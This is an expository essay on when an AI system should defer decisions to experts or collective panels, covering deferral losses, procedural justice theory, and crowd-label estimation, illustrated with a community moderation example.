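# When an AI should hand a decision to a collective procedure whose verdict is itself the standard

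## What does a deferral loss measure, and what must be known to compute it?

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning about systems that can either decide a case or defer it, which means passing it to someone else, usually a human expert. A hospital's model, for example, might read the easy chest X-rays and defer the others to a radiologist. In training, such a system minimises the deferral loss, which adds the loss from the model's decisions on the cases it keeps to the loss from the expert's decisions on the cases it defers.

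A deferral loss ordinarily counts mistakes, both the AI's and those of whoever it defers to. Other people can check a radiologist's reading, for example, because the patient either has pneumonia or does not. Many decisions go instead to a collective procedure, such as a jury, an appeal court or a members' vote, which has set rules on who takes part and how their views become a single decision, or verdict. Some verdicts have no independent correct answer to check them against. An AI system that could hand cases to such a procedure would still need a rule for when to do so, and the usual rule compares two error rates, one of which nobody can measure when the verdict can't be checked.

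### Refusing at a fixed price

The oldest form of the problem has no expert in it. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, studied pattern-recognition systems that may refuse to classify an input, and described the best rule for refusing. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, restate it in current notation. Each refusal costs a fixed amount c. Each classification costs whatever loss it incurs against the true label. For an input x, the best policy finds the answer with the smallest expected loss and refuses if even that loss exceeds c. If a mistake costs 1 and a correct answer costs nothing, the smallest expected loss is just the chance that the best guess is wrong:

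refuse when 1 − max P(y | x) > c

Here P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right label for x, and the maximum runs over all labels. With c at 0.1, the system answers only when its most likely label has at least a 90% chance of being right. With two labels and c above 0.5, it never refuses, since the more likely label is wrong at most half the time.

Someone has to set c, and Franc and colleagues point out that this is hard when mistakes and refusals are measured in different units, such as misdiagnoses and minutes of a doctor's time. One can avoid setting c by fixing the error rate to tolerate on answered cases and answering as many as possible, or by fixing the share of cases to answer and minimising the error on them. Franc and colleagues proved that both alternatives lead to the same kind of policy as Chow's, which orders cases by the expected loss of the best guess and refuses those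 above a threshold.

### Putting the expert into the loss

A refused case does not go away. Somebody decides it, well or badly, and a constant c takes no account of which. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects melanoma and is poor at spotting the non-pigmented kind. Chow's rule would have it pass those cases to the doctor. But the doctor may be even worse at them, in which case the model's shaky guess is the better one to use. Madras and colleagues therefore replaced the constant price with the expert's own loss. For a single case the cost becomes

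(1 − s) · ℓ(y, model's decision) + s · ℓ(y, expert's decision) + s · γ

The switch s is 1 if the model defers the case and 0 if it keeps it. The function ℓ measures how bad a decision is when the true label is y. The first term is the loss from the model's decision on a case it keeps, the second is the loss from the expert's decision on a case it defers, and the third adds a constant γ for each deferral. The deferral loss is the sum of these terms over all cases. Chow's model is the special case in which the expert's loss is the same amount α on every case, so deferring is equivalent to refusing with a penalty of α + γ.

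Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, extended the loss to any number of labels and worked out the optimal rule. Write h(x) for the model's decision, m for the expert's, and r(x) = 1 for deferral. The version that counts mistakes is

L(h, r) = E( 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} )

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases as they arise. To minimise it, take each x separately. Keeping the case costs at best 1 − max P(y | x). Deferring it costs 1 − P(m = y | x), the chance that the expert is wrong on a case that looks like this one. Hence:

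defer when P(m = y | x) ≥ max P(y | x)

The model should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best guess. The expert can be more accurate even if the model makes the best possible use of x, because the expert may have information missing from x, such as the patient's history. If each consultation carries a fee c, the model should defer only if the expert's accuracy exceeds its own by at least c, as *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) explains.

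Suppose a hospital finds that on one type of scan its doctor is right 85% of the time and its model 78%. The average loss, measured in wrong readings per scan, is 0.22 if the model decides and 0.15 if it defers, so the model should defer if only mistakes count. But deferring also takes the doctor's time. If the hospital considers one wrong reading as bad as fifty consultations, each consultation adds 0.02 to the loss. The loss from deferring is then 0.17, so the model should still defer. If the hospital considers one wrong reading only as bad as ten consultations, each consultation adds 0.10, the loss from deferring is 0.25, and the model should keep the scans even though it reads them less accurately. The two options are equal when a consultation adds 0.07, the gap between the two accuracies.

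Other types of scan show why the formula must include the expert's accuracy. With the fee still at 0.02, consider a Chow-style rule that refuses to predict when the model's chance of error exceeds 0.17, the right threshold for the first type. On a second type, the model is right 70% of the time and the doctor 60%. The rule sends these scans to the doctor because the model's chance of error is 0.30, so the hospital pays for worse readings. On a third type, the model is right 95% of the time and the doctor 99%. The rule leaves these scans with the model, although the expected loss is 0.05 for keeping them and only 0.03 for deferring, including the fee.

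### Where the 85% comes from

Somebody had to measure the doctor. They took scans of that type, recorded what the doctor said about each, and compared the readings with something else, perhaps a biopsy or the later course of the disease. Computing the loss therefore takes:

- a true label y for each case;
- the expert's decision m on the same case;
- independence between them, in the sense that nobody arrived at the label by consulting the expert's decision.

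Mozannar and Sontag therefore assume a training set of triples (x, y, m), and *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes the standard set-up in the same way. Each label y must be paired with the expert's decision m on the same case because P(m = y | x) depends on the two jointly. Training also uses the expert's correctness. The mistake-counting loss is too hard to optimise directly, so Mozannar and Sontag train on a smoother substitute, in which the term that raises the model's score for deferring is active only on cases where m = y.

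The label must be independent of the doctor's reading, which is easy to overlook. If the hospital records the doctor's own reading as the label, the doctor scores 100% regardless of skill, and the model's 78% becomes the rate at which it agrees with that doctor. Partial dependence has a similar but smaller effect. If the label is the majority opinion of three doctors, including this one, it will tend to inflate this doctor's score.

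Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, complain that these requirements are often unfeasible and that practitioners often lack, among other things, labels independent of the humans. In their running example, online payment fraud, human analysts review perhaps 5% of purchases, the ones hardest for the model to classify, so there are no human decisions on the rest. Predicting the missing decisions with a model of the analysts works badly, because the purchases they reviewed differ from those they didn't. Some labels are missing too, because nobody learns whether a purchase the company declined was fraudulent, just as nobody learns whether a defendant kept in jail would have been rearrested. Madras and colleagues had earlier found real decisions hard to obtain and evaluate, so they tested their method on partly synthetic ones.

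These obstacles are serious, but they only make it hard to observe a label that exists. The declined purchase was either fraudulent or not, and a company could find out how often its analysts are wrong by letting a random sample of suspicious purchases through.

### What recent work charges the expert for

Work from 2025 and 2026 has greatly reduced the need for expert decisions. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the available experts change over time, and the learner observes only whether the action it took was correct. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) lets human accuracy vary with workload. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) addresses the cost of querying experts during training and notes that earlier consistency analyses generally assume that label and cost information is available or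 can be acquired.

The penalty for using an expert has changed much less. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026) describes a common choice, which is 1 if the expert's prediction differs from the label, plus a constant for consulting the expert. Dang and colleagues use the same two terms with adjustable weights. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows losses other than a count of mistakes, but it still scores the expert against the label, and every record in its training data has a label.

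The mathematics does not require this. The general form of Mozannar and Sontag's loss accepts any expert cost that is a function of the case, the label and the expert's decision. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, proves guarantees for deferral to several experts assuming only that the costs are bounded, and offers the expert's accuracy plus a constant as one natural choice. Some work includes other costs. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) considers a language model that sends queries to a queue of human experts, and its objective includes the costs of expert review and of keeping queries waiting.

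The loss therefore allows any expert cost, but the choice of cost is hard to justify. If the cost does not depend on y, someone has to set it, as in Chow's model, though it may now differ from case to case. A cost that does depend on y can only be computed if y exists. Dang and colleagues write that deferring to experts would otherwise be "ill-posed", because "expert reliability can only be assessed relative to a consistent source of truth".

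### A panel with no answer key

Suppose an AI assistant decides whether reported posts in an online community break the community's rules. It can also convene a panel of 11 users to review a post and vote on it, and the majority's verdict binds everyone, including the assistant. Each panel takes up its members' time. The convening cost expresses that burden as a fraction of the loss from one wrong decision. If the community would accept at most twenty panels to prevent one wrong decision, the convening cost is 0.05.

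Most of the hospital's formula also applies here. The post is x, the assistant's decision is h(x), the panel's verdict is m, and the cost of convening the panel is c. That leaves y, the standard against which decisions are scored.

For some rules, the correct answer is easy to find. If the community allows at most three links per post, anyone can count the links, and a panel that miscounts is wrong. The ordinary deferral loss works for that rule. A rule against demeaning other members is different, because no later test or event will reveal that a post the panel left up was demeaning. A complaint from a member would only add another opinion, and an appeal would only produce another verdict.

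Datasets for training moderation systems contain labels for this sort of thing, but in two 2026 papers at most three annotators decided each label. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which concerns harmful posts about US elections, uses the majority vote of three annotators as its "ground truth". In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They disagreed about 31 posts in a random sample, settled 21 of them by discussion, and left the other 10 to a third annotator. The third annotator settled all 283 disagreements on two further sets, of moderated and near-moderated posts. There were no disagreements about posts in the safe set. Most of the disputes were about rudeness, intolerance and threats, which is roughly what a rule against demeaning people would cover.

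These labels are themselves verdicts from smaller panels. Scoring the eleven users against them would let two or three outside annotators overrule the people the community authorised to decide. Other annotators might also have chosen different labels. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation practice, reports a finding that changing the composition of a jury altered 14% of toxicity classifications.

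*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* defends majority voting partly on the grounds that a true label exists and each voter perceives it imperfectly. It cites a theoretical result that label error falls exponentially as more workers vote. On that view, the panel has an error rate like the doctor's, and a large enough crowd would reveal it. But the result assumes a true label and doesn't show that "demeaning" has one. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) drops the assumption for hate speech and treats each annotation as a valid expression of one person's perspective, not an error. The community still needs a single decision on each post and uses the panel to make it. Whether the verdict makes that decision right or only makes it final depends on what authority the community has given the panel. In both cases, the assistant has no y with which to compute 1{m ≠ y} unless it uses the verdict itself, and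 then the panel's error is zero on every post.

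## When is a collective verdict the standard, and when is it only evidence?

Whether the panel of eleven users can be wrong about a post depends on what the community wants from the panel. Philosophers have asked a similar question about trials, elections and games. They usually start with *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999), which sorts procedures by whether anything outside the procedure makes its outcome right.

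### Cakes, trials and bets

Several people want to divide a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. They let one person cut it and take the last piece. That person wants as large a piece as possible, so they cut equal slices. Rawls calls this perfect procedural justice, because people know what a fair division is before anyone cuts the cake and have a procedure sure to produce it. He thinks it is rare, if it exists at all, in cases of much practical interest.

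A criminal trial is Rawls's example of imperfect procedural justice. The right outcome is fixed in advance, since the court should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But no workable set of rules always produces that outcome. A court can follow the law carefully and still convict an innocent person because of an unlucky combination of circumstances, even though no one is at fault.

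Gambling illustrates pure procedural justice. Suppose some people make a series of fair bets, meaning that they bet voluntarily, nobody cheats, and no bet favours either side on average. Whatever division of their money results is fair, because only the betting makes one division fairer than another. Rawls adds that they must actually make the bets, since almost any division could have come from some series of fair ones.

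One can't always tell from a procedure whether its verdict is the standard or only evidence. According to Rawls, utilitarians see the main institutions of society as imperfect procedures for maximising total satisfaction, because they judge every distribution of goods by that total. Rawls wanted to design the same institutions as a pure procedure, whose results would be just because the system was just. Similarly, someone who knows only that eleven users vote and the majority wins can't tell whether the panel's verdict is evidence of the right answer, like a trial's, or the standard itself, like the outcome of a bet.

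### What a majority vote might be for

Political philosophers disagree about where democratic votes belong. The most optimistic view of their accuracy comes from Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each of n voters (an odd number) independently picks the right one with probability p. The majority is then right with probability

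Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. Condorcet's jury theorem generalises this: if p is above one half, a large enough group is almost infallible. It offers a reason to count votes instead of tossing a coin or letting one randomly chosen person decide. Rousseau, Condorcet's contemporary, thought that outvoted citizens should conclude that they had been mistaken about what the community as a whole wills.

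But someone has to establish that p is above one half. If p is 40%, the same arithmetic implies that a majority of 101 voters will be wrong about 98% of the time. Estlund (*Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, 1997) argues that an outvoted citizen has no firmer basis for believing the other voters competent than for believing that they got this question wrong. The citizen's disagreement with the result is itself some reason to doubt their competence. Estlund adds that nobody knows how much voters can influence one another before the independence assumption fails, and that many political choices have more than two options. I find the doubt about competence the most damaging, because it applies even when voters are independent and the question is yes-or-no.

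Estlund's own position, epistemic proceduralism, requires much less of voters. If a vote's only merit were that it treats everyone equally, a coin toss would do as well, because it gives no one more influence than anyone else. Hardly anyone would accept laws made by coin toss, so people must also expect votes to produce better decisions than chance would. Having the best judgement still does not entitle people to rule, because others can reasonably deny that they have it. As Estlund (2009) puts it in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He concludes that a decision is legitimate if it comes from a procedure that does better than chance and is the most accurate of those that all reasonable people could accept.

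On this view a decision can be both wrong and binding. Estlund's model is the jury. A jailer who believes that a convicted prisoner is innocent should not unlock the cell, and a neighbour who believes that an acquitted man is guilty should not punish him. They have this duty partly because trials tend to get things right. If juries convicted at random, it would be hard to see why a jailer should heed them. But the duty holds even when the jury is mistaken, and it does not require anyone to believe that the verdict is correct.

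Monaghan (2022), in *The Limits of Instrumental Proceduralism*, objects that Estlund's requirement that a procedure be better than random is far too weak. He imagines a barista who guesses customers' orders by tossing a coin weighted very slightly towards the right answer. The barista is right 50.01% of the time, and his guesses deserve almost no trust. Monaghan argues that a procedure this weak would likewise give its decisions little or no legitimacy. Estlund also requires the procedure to be the best of the acceptable ones, but this does little to answer the objection if the best is barely better than chance.

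Monaghan's other complaint concerns predictable failures. If the members of a large electorate are right 51% of the time on six questions out of ten and 30% of the time on the other four, then by Condorcet's arithmetic the majority is almost always right on the six and almost always wrong on the four. It is right about 60% of the time overall, which is better than chance. Estlund uses this kind of variation to show that a majority can be moderately reliable without being nearly infallible. But if everyone knows which four questions the majority will get wrong, its overall record is a poor reason to accept its answers to them. Monaghan would deny legitimacy to such failures, and would also require that a procedure's mistakes fall fairly evenly across the population.

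Peter (2008), in *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism*, drops the independent standard altogether. People disagree, with good reasons, about which state of society is best. She argues that respecting this disagreement means treating people as agents who form their own goals, and so letting them take part in judging the options. Their participation is part of what makes a decision legitimate, whether or not it improves the outcome. Peter also values what people learn from one another while deliberating, including from those who still dissent at the end. She objects that Estlund's view tends to treat lasting dissent as somebody's mistake. On her account, a decision is legitimate if the process that led to it distributed political power fairly and treated people fairly as sources of knowledge.

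Estlund had raised a problem for a related view a decade earlier. If deliberation is valuable because it picks out the better reasons, then something other than the procedure must make those reasons better, so the view still relies on an independent standard. Peter avoids this problem by judging ways of producing knowledge on their own merits rather than by how often they reach a truth fixed in advance.

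The coin toss is harder for her to answer. She replies that it would skip the deliberation in which people form their preferences and set the agenda. That works against a coin toss that replaces the whole process, but Estlund also described a version in which citizens deliberate fully and then toss a coin between the options that still have support. They would learn just as much from one another, so a defender of voting needs a further reason to count votes at the end.

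### A final decision can still be wrong

These arguments concern a decision's legitimacy, which is separate from its correctness. The same distinction applies to supreme courts. Nobody can appeal their rulings, but the law is not simply whatever they say it is. Hart uses a game to explain why in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* of *The Concept of Law*.

Players can keep score without an official by applying the scoring rule themselves, and they mostly agree. If they then appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, their own statements of the score no longer affect the result, and in that sense the score is what the scorer says it is. But the scoring rule has not changed, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. A scorer who records a run when the batsman never moved has made a mistake, even though the run counts.

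Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", which has no scoring rule except whatever the scorer chooses, so the scorer's rulings can be neither right nor wrong. In cricket, a player who says that a run was scored is applying the scoring rule unofficially, not predicting the scorer's ruling. In scorer's discretion, a player's statement about the score can only be a prediction of the ruling.

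The scorer cannot use such predictions as a guide in either game. A scorer told to "record a run if that is what you are going to record" would comply whether or not they recorded one, so they need some other basis for choosing. In cricket, that basis is the scoring rule. Hart makes the same point about the theory that legal rules are predictions of what courts will do. The theory could at most describe how private individuals and their advisers talk about the law. A judge cannot decide a case by predicting their own decision.

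An AI assistant outside the panel is in the adviser's position, so it can sensibly forecast the verdict. The panel's members cannot judge a post by predicting their own verdict. If they voted for whatever the assistant forecast, every forecast would come true regardless of what the post said.

Hart also explained why forecasts of court rulings are often accurate. Judges treat rules as standards they have to follow, so we can predict their rulings much as we can predict that a chess player will move a bishop diagonally. But Hart thought that every rule has both a core of settled meaning and an area of "open texture" where the official has to choose, and that in this area an adviser can often offer only a guarded forecast. *Hart on Judicial Discretion* stresses that he never denied that judges have discretion, only that they have as much as the scorer in the invented game.

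### Three kinds of verdict

A deferral loss depends on whether some answer is right independently of the verdict and whether people have to follow the verdict.

If there is no independently right answer and people must follow the verdict, the verdict is constitutive, meaning that it makes its answer the right one. If the online community lets a panel choose the picture at the top of its home page, the chosen picture is the right one to display because the panel chose it. In *On Christiano's The Constitution of Equality*, Estlund (2009) describes a similar case in which three friends don't much mind which film they see but insist on equal votes if they are going to vote.

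When the panel's verdict is itself the standard, the panel has no meaningful error rate, because scoring it against its own verdicts always gives zero. People can still measure how often the procedure goes wrong, for example because somebody bribes a member or the organisers seat nine people instead of eleven. A result like that is defective because the panel did not follow its own rules, even though a properly run panel might have chosen the same picture.

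A verdict is binding but fallible if people must follow it even though an independent standard could show it to be wrong. A panel's rulings on the community's limit of three links per post are like this if the panel has the last word. Suppose the panel miscounts on 4% of posts and the assistant on 1%. These error rates mean what they did for the doctor and the hospital's model, and the assistant should normally count the links itself. But once the panel has ruled on a post, the assistant must follow the ruling even if it can see a fourth link. The error rates should affect whether to convene the panel but not whether to obey it, at least while mistakes stay rare. Hart thought that if a scorer ignored the scoring rule often enough and the players accepted it, they would no longer be playing cricket.

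A verdict that is only evidence doesn't bind anyone. Suppose the moderators ask a panel whether a photograph shows the flood described in its caption. The panel's answer doesn't affect whether the picture was taken at the flood, and the moderators will rely on the original file instead if the photographer produces it. The panel has an ordinary error rate, although the moderators may have trouble measuring it.

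The remaining verdicts are opinion polls. They record what the members think, but nobody has to follow them, and there is no independent standard to score them against.

The philosophers' positions correspond roughly to the three kinds. Rousseau's outvoted citizen treats the result as evidence about a fact, and Estlund's jailer treats it as binding but fallible. Peter's account is the closest to a constitutive verdict, but the fit is loose because she is writing about legitimacy and wants dissent to continue after the vote.

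A single rule can produce more than one kind of case. The community's rule against demeaning other members clearly covers some posts, and a panel that left up a post calling a member vermin would have misapplied it. But the wording may not settle whether a sarcastic joke between two people who know each other breaks the rule. If the community has authorised the panel to settle such cases, its verdict on them is much closer to being the standard itself. The panel then has an error rate only on the clear posts, while the borderline posts are the ones an assistant would most want to hand over to it.

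### Measuring error without an answer key

When a verdict is only evidence, statisticians can estimate how often voters are wrong even if nobody ever learns the right answers. The standard method is a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) describes how the model assumes votes are produced. Each case has one true answer, which nobody sees, and each voter has a fixed rate of mistaking any given answer for any other. The model also assumes that, given the true answer, voters err independently of each other.

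Fitting the model means guessing the answers and the error rates in turn. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, used it in this way:

1. Estimate the most likely answer for each clip from the votes.
2. Work out each voter's error rates, treating those answers as correct.
3. Estimate the answers again, giving more weight to voters with lower error rates.
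4. Repeat until a stopping rule is met.

It may seem odd that votes alone can reveal who is accurate, but with three voters one can do the calculation by hand. Take questions with two equally likely answers, and assume that each voter errs equally often on both. Voter 1 is right with probability p₁ and voter 2 with probability p₂. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

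a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Doubling this, subtracting 1 and factorising gives

(2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) = 2a₁₂ − 1

The right-hand side contains only the agreement rate, which anyone can observe. One such equation has two unknowns, but a third voter brings the total to three equations and three unknowns. Multiplying the two equations that involve voter 1 and dividing by the one that doesn't gives

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

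Suppose voters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, voters 1 and 3 on 66%, and voters 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is 0.8 and voter 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for voter 2 and 70% for voter 3. *Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presents a fast method for labelling training data that applies this calculation to three label sources at a time.

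However, the square root can be positive or negative, so voters who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree with each other exactly as often as these three do. Fu and colleagues therefore assume that the sources are better than random on average. Condorcet's theorem needs much the same assumption, and Estlund's doubt about it applies here too, because agreement among voters cannot show that they are better than chance.

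Agreement can mislead in other ways too. If three voters approve every post without reading it, they always agree, so the formula rates them as perfectly accurate even when half the posts break the rules. The formula fails because these voters are always right about acceptable posts and always wrong about the others. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out more generally that an agreement rate combines a voter's separate error rates for the two answers. The full Dawid-Skene model keeps them separate, but it still assumes independent errors, so it will overestimate the accuracy of voters who all trust the same misleading caption.

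A few known answers help a lot. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the model to labels from two language models, although the calculation above needs at least three voters, and used 400 human annotations to set the model's starting values.

Researchers have used estimated answers to train systems that call on humans. *Learning to Complement with Multiple Humans (LECOMH)* (Zhang, Wells and Carneiro, 2023) describes a system trained on images that each have several fallible human labels but no true label. *CROWDLAB* (2022) combines those labels with the AI's prediction to produce a consensus label and a confidence score, and the system discards images that score 0.5 or less. It then learns how many people, if any, to consult about each image by minimising its loss against the consensus label plus a penalty for each person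 consulted. One test used 6,160 patches of colon tissue, each labelled by three experts.

The deferral loss uses the consensus label in place of y. That is reasonable for tissue, which has some condition whether or not the experts can agree on it. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) cuts the number of expert labels required by up to 91.3%, but it still needs some assessments of each expert, and it leaves inferring expertise from patterns of disagreement to future work.

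### A minority that isn't mistaken

All of this assumes that each case has one true answer. Suppose three members of the online community vote on many posts under the rule against demeaning people. Ana and Ben think that mocking someone's religion is acceptable but mocking the person is not. Carla thinks both are demeaning, so her view differs from theirs on 40% of the posts. Each member votes in line with their own view 95% of the time and makes random mistakes on the rest.

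Ana and Ben agree on 90.5% of posts, and Carla agrees with each of them on 58.1%. With these rates, the formula gives Ana and Ben an estimated accuracy of 95% and Carla 59%, little better than chance. Yet Carla applied her reading of the rule as consistently as they applied theirs. If someone who shared Carla's reading replaced Ben, Carla would score 95% and Ana 59%, even though neither had changed a vote.

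Disagreement of this sort can be worth keeping. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used a dataset in which 100 people had judged how one sentence bears on another. Models trained on the full spread of answers were better at predicting which items divide people than models trained only on the majority answer. Peter objected that Estlund's theory tends to treat lasting dissent as error. A Dawid-Skene model treats dissent as error by assumption and estimates an error rate for each annotator.

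The accuracy estimates can change decisions, because the model uses them to weight each vote. With two possible answers, the weight is log(p / (1 − p)), which is about 2.94 for a voter with an estimated accuracy of 95% and 0.36 for one at 59%. Suppose a panel of eleven has seven members who share Ana's view and four who share Carla's. While discussing one post, Carla's side persuades two of the seven. The panel votes 6 to 5 to remove the post, and under the community's rules that is the verdict. The weighted count is about 14.7 to 7.3 for leaving it up. An assistant trained on the weighted answers would learn that the panel got this post wrong, although the panel did what the community set it up to do.

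A careful analyst could tell from the votes that the panel contains two coherent groups. If Carla and a like-minded member were really 59% accurate and erred independently, they would agree on only about 52% of posts. In fact they would agree on 90.5%.

No one can tell from the votes alone whether the smaller group has different values or shares a mistake. Four people who had misread the rule in the same way could cast the same votes as four people who had thought about it and disagreed with the rest. To tell these cases apart, someone has to know whether the question has an answer that the panel could get wrong, which depends on the rule and on the authority the community gave the panel.

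## What is left of the loss if the verdict is right by definition?

Suppose the online community has decided that, for borderline posts under its rule against demeaning members, whatever a properly run panel votes for is the right decision. The verdict is then constitutive, and it gives the assistant a standard for its own decisions. To adapt the hospital's deferral loss, we only need to replace the true label with the panel's verdict. For simplicity, assume for now that any properly chosen panel would return the same verdict on a given post, though the assistant may be unsure what that verdict would be.

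### Scoring the panel against itself

The mistake-counting loss has one term for cases the model keeps and one for cases it defers. With the verdict m in place of the label y, it becomes

L(h, r) = E( 1{h(x) ≠ m} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ m} · 1{r(x) = 1} )

The panel's verdict is the standard, so it can't be wrong and the second term is always zero. The assistant incurs a loss only when it keeps a post and decides it differently from the panel, so it can reduce the loss to zero by deferring every post.

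The optimal rule that Mozannar and Sontag derived gives the same answer, because the expert's chance of being right is now 1 on every post. An assistant that predicted 999 out of 1,000 verdicts correctly would still defer every post. Deciding and deferring tie only when the assistant is completely certain of the verdict, and the rule defers then too.

### What a model would learn from this loss

A model trained in the usual way would learn to defer everything too. Mozannar and Sontag's substitute loss treats deferral as one more answer the model can give, so the assistant chooses between "remove", "leave up" and "defer". It gives each option a score, a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the assistant picks the option with the largest share. For each record, the loss is

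−log(share of y) − 1{m = y} · log(share of deferral)

The first term rewards the model for putting a large share on the right label, and the second for putting a large share on deferral. If the verdict is the label, the expert is right on every record, so both terms always apply.

Mozannar and Sontag worked out the shares that minimise the average loss. Label i gets P(y = i | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x)), and deferral gets P(m = y | x) / (1 + P(m = y | x)). When P(m = y | x) is 1, deferral gets one half and the labels split the other half in proportion to their probabilities. If the panel has a 70% chance of removing a post, the shares are 0.35 for removing it, 0.15 for leaving it up and 0.5 for deferring. If that chance is 99%, removal still gets only 0.495.

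Their loss also has an optional weight, α, which multiplies the first term on records where the expert was right. They suggest tuning it. With verdicts as labels, the weight applies to every record, and the same calculation shows that the model defers when its best guess has a probability of at most 1/α. With α at 1.05, it would keep posts whose verdict it could predict with more than about 95% confidence. The weight would then act as an unstated penalty for convening a panel, although nobody had chosen it for that purpose. Tuning α to minimise the mistake-counting loss would not give a sensible penalty, because deferring every post already brings that loss to zero.

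### Charging for the panel

The cost of convening a panel has to enter the loss openly. If each panel costs c, the loss becomes

L(h, r) = E( 1{h(x) ≠ m} · 1{r(x) = 0} + c · 1{r(x) = 1} )

For any one post, deferring costs c. Keeping the post costs at best the chance that the assistant's most likely verdict is not the one the panel would give. Hence:

defer when 1 − max P(m = v | x) > c

where v runs over the possible verdicts. This is Chow's rule with the verdict as the label. The left-hand side is the verdict-prediction error, and it has taken over the whole job that two error rates did in the hospital.

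Minimising the training loss now gives sensible decisions as well. In its general form, Mozannar and Sontag's loss weights each option by how far its penalty is below the largest penalty. If the panel would remove a post, the penalty is 0 for removing it, c for deferring it and 1 for leaving it up, so the weights are 1, 1 − c and 0. The loss is lowest when each verdict v gets a share of P(m = v | x) / (2 − c) and deferral gets (1 − c) / (2 − c). With c at 0.05, deferral gets about 0.487. If a post has a 97% chance of removal, removal gets about 0.497, so the assistant removes it. At 90%, removal gets about 0.462, so the assistant convenes a panel.

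Suppose the community receives 1,000 reports a year and the loss from convening the panel is still 0.05. The losses below are in units of one wrong decision, meaning one that differs from the verdict the panel would have given.

| Posts | Verdict-prediction error | Loss if the assistant decides | Loss if panels decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 clear | 1% | 7 | 35 |
| 200 doubtful | 8% | 16 | 10 |
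| 100 hard | 40% | 40 | 5 |

The yearly loss is 63 if the assistant decides everything and 50 if panels do. Under the rule, the assistant decides the clear posts and panels decide the rest, and the loss is 22.

The rule also needs less data than the hospital's, since a post and its verdict are enough.

The substitution is safe only where the verdict is the standard. For the limit of three links per post, suppose again that the panel miscounts on 4% of posts and the assistant on 1%. If their mistakes are independent, they disagree on about 4.9% of posts. An assistant trained on verdicts as labels would treat all of that disagreement as its own error. At any convening cost below 0.049, it would call panels and replace its counts with less accurate ones.

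Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, built something close to this rule for commercial content moderation. A language model decides whether a post or video breaks a policy. A second, much simpler model estimates the chance that the decision is right, using the first model's probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it labelled the case inconclusive. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the case goes to a human reviewer. Bachar and colleagues set the loss from a review at about 0.64 of the loss from a mistake and assumed that review always fixes the mistake, so in effect they treated the reviewer's answer as the standard.

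On a set of texts released by OpenAI, with GPT-4o mini as the moderator, the system sent 148 cases to reviewers, while the cheapest of the simpler confidence measures sent 331. The second model was also better at telling right decisions from wrong ones. But the reported cost of $38, against $127 for never using a reviewer, is too low. The cost formula adds the cost of each missed mistake and subtracts the same amount for each caught one, so it counts caught mistakes twice. The test set contained 150 mistakes, so each mistake costs about $0.85 and each review about $0.54. The 148 reviews alone would cost about $80. The double counting also lowers the threshold for review. At these prices, Chow's rule would send a case to a reviewer only if the chance of a mistake exceeded 64%, but under this formula a chance above 32% is enough.

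### When one mistake is worse than another

Counting mistakes treats every departure from the verdict alike. The community may think it much worse to leave up a post that a panel would remove than to remove one that a panel would leave up. Let ℓ(a, v) be the loss from taking action a when the panel would have returned verdict v, with no loss when the two match. The assistant should work out the expected loss of each action and compare the smallest with the convening cost:

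defer when min over a of Σ P(m = v | x) · ℓ(a, v) > c

where the sum runs over the possible verdicts. If every mismatch costs 1, this reduces to the previous rule.

Suppose a wrongful removal counts as a loss of 1, a missed removal as a loss of 4, and convening a panel still as a loss of 0.05. If p is the chance that the panel would remove the post, leaving it up has an expected loss of 4p and removing it has an expected loss of 1 − p. The assistant should leave up posts with p of 1.25% or less, remove posts with p of 95% or more, and convene a panel for everything between. If the two errors were equally bad, with a loss of 1 each, it would leave up anything below 5%. A post with a 3% chance of removal therefore now goes to a panel, even though the assistant is 97% sure the panel would leave it up.

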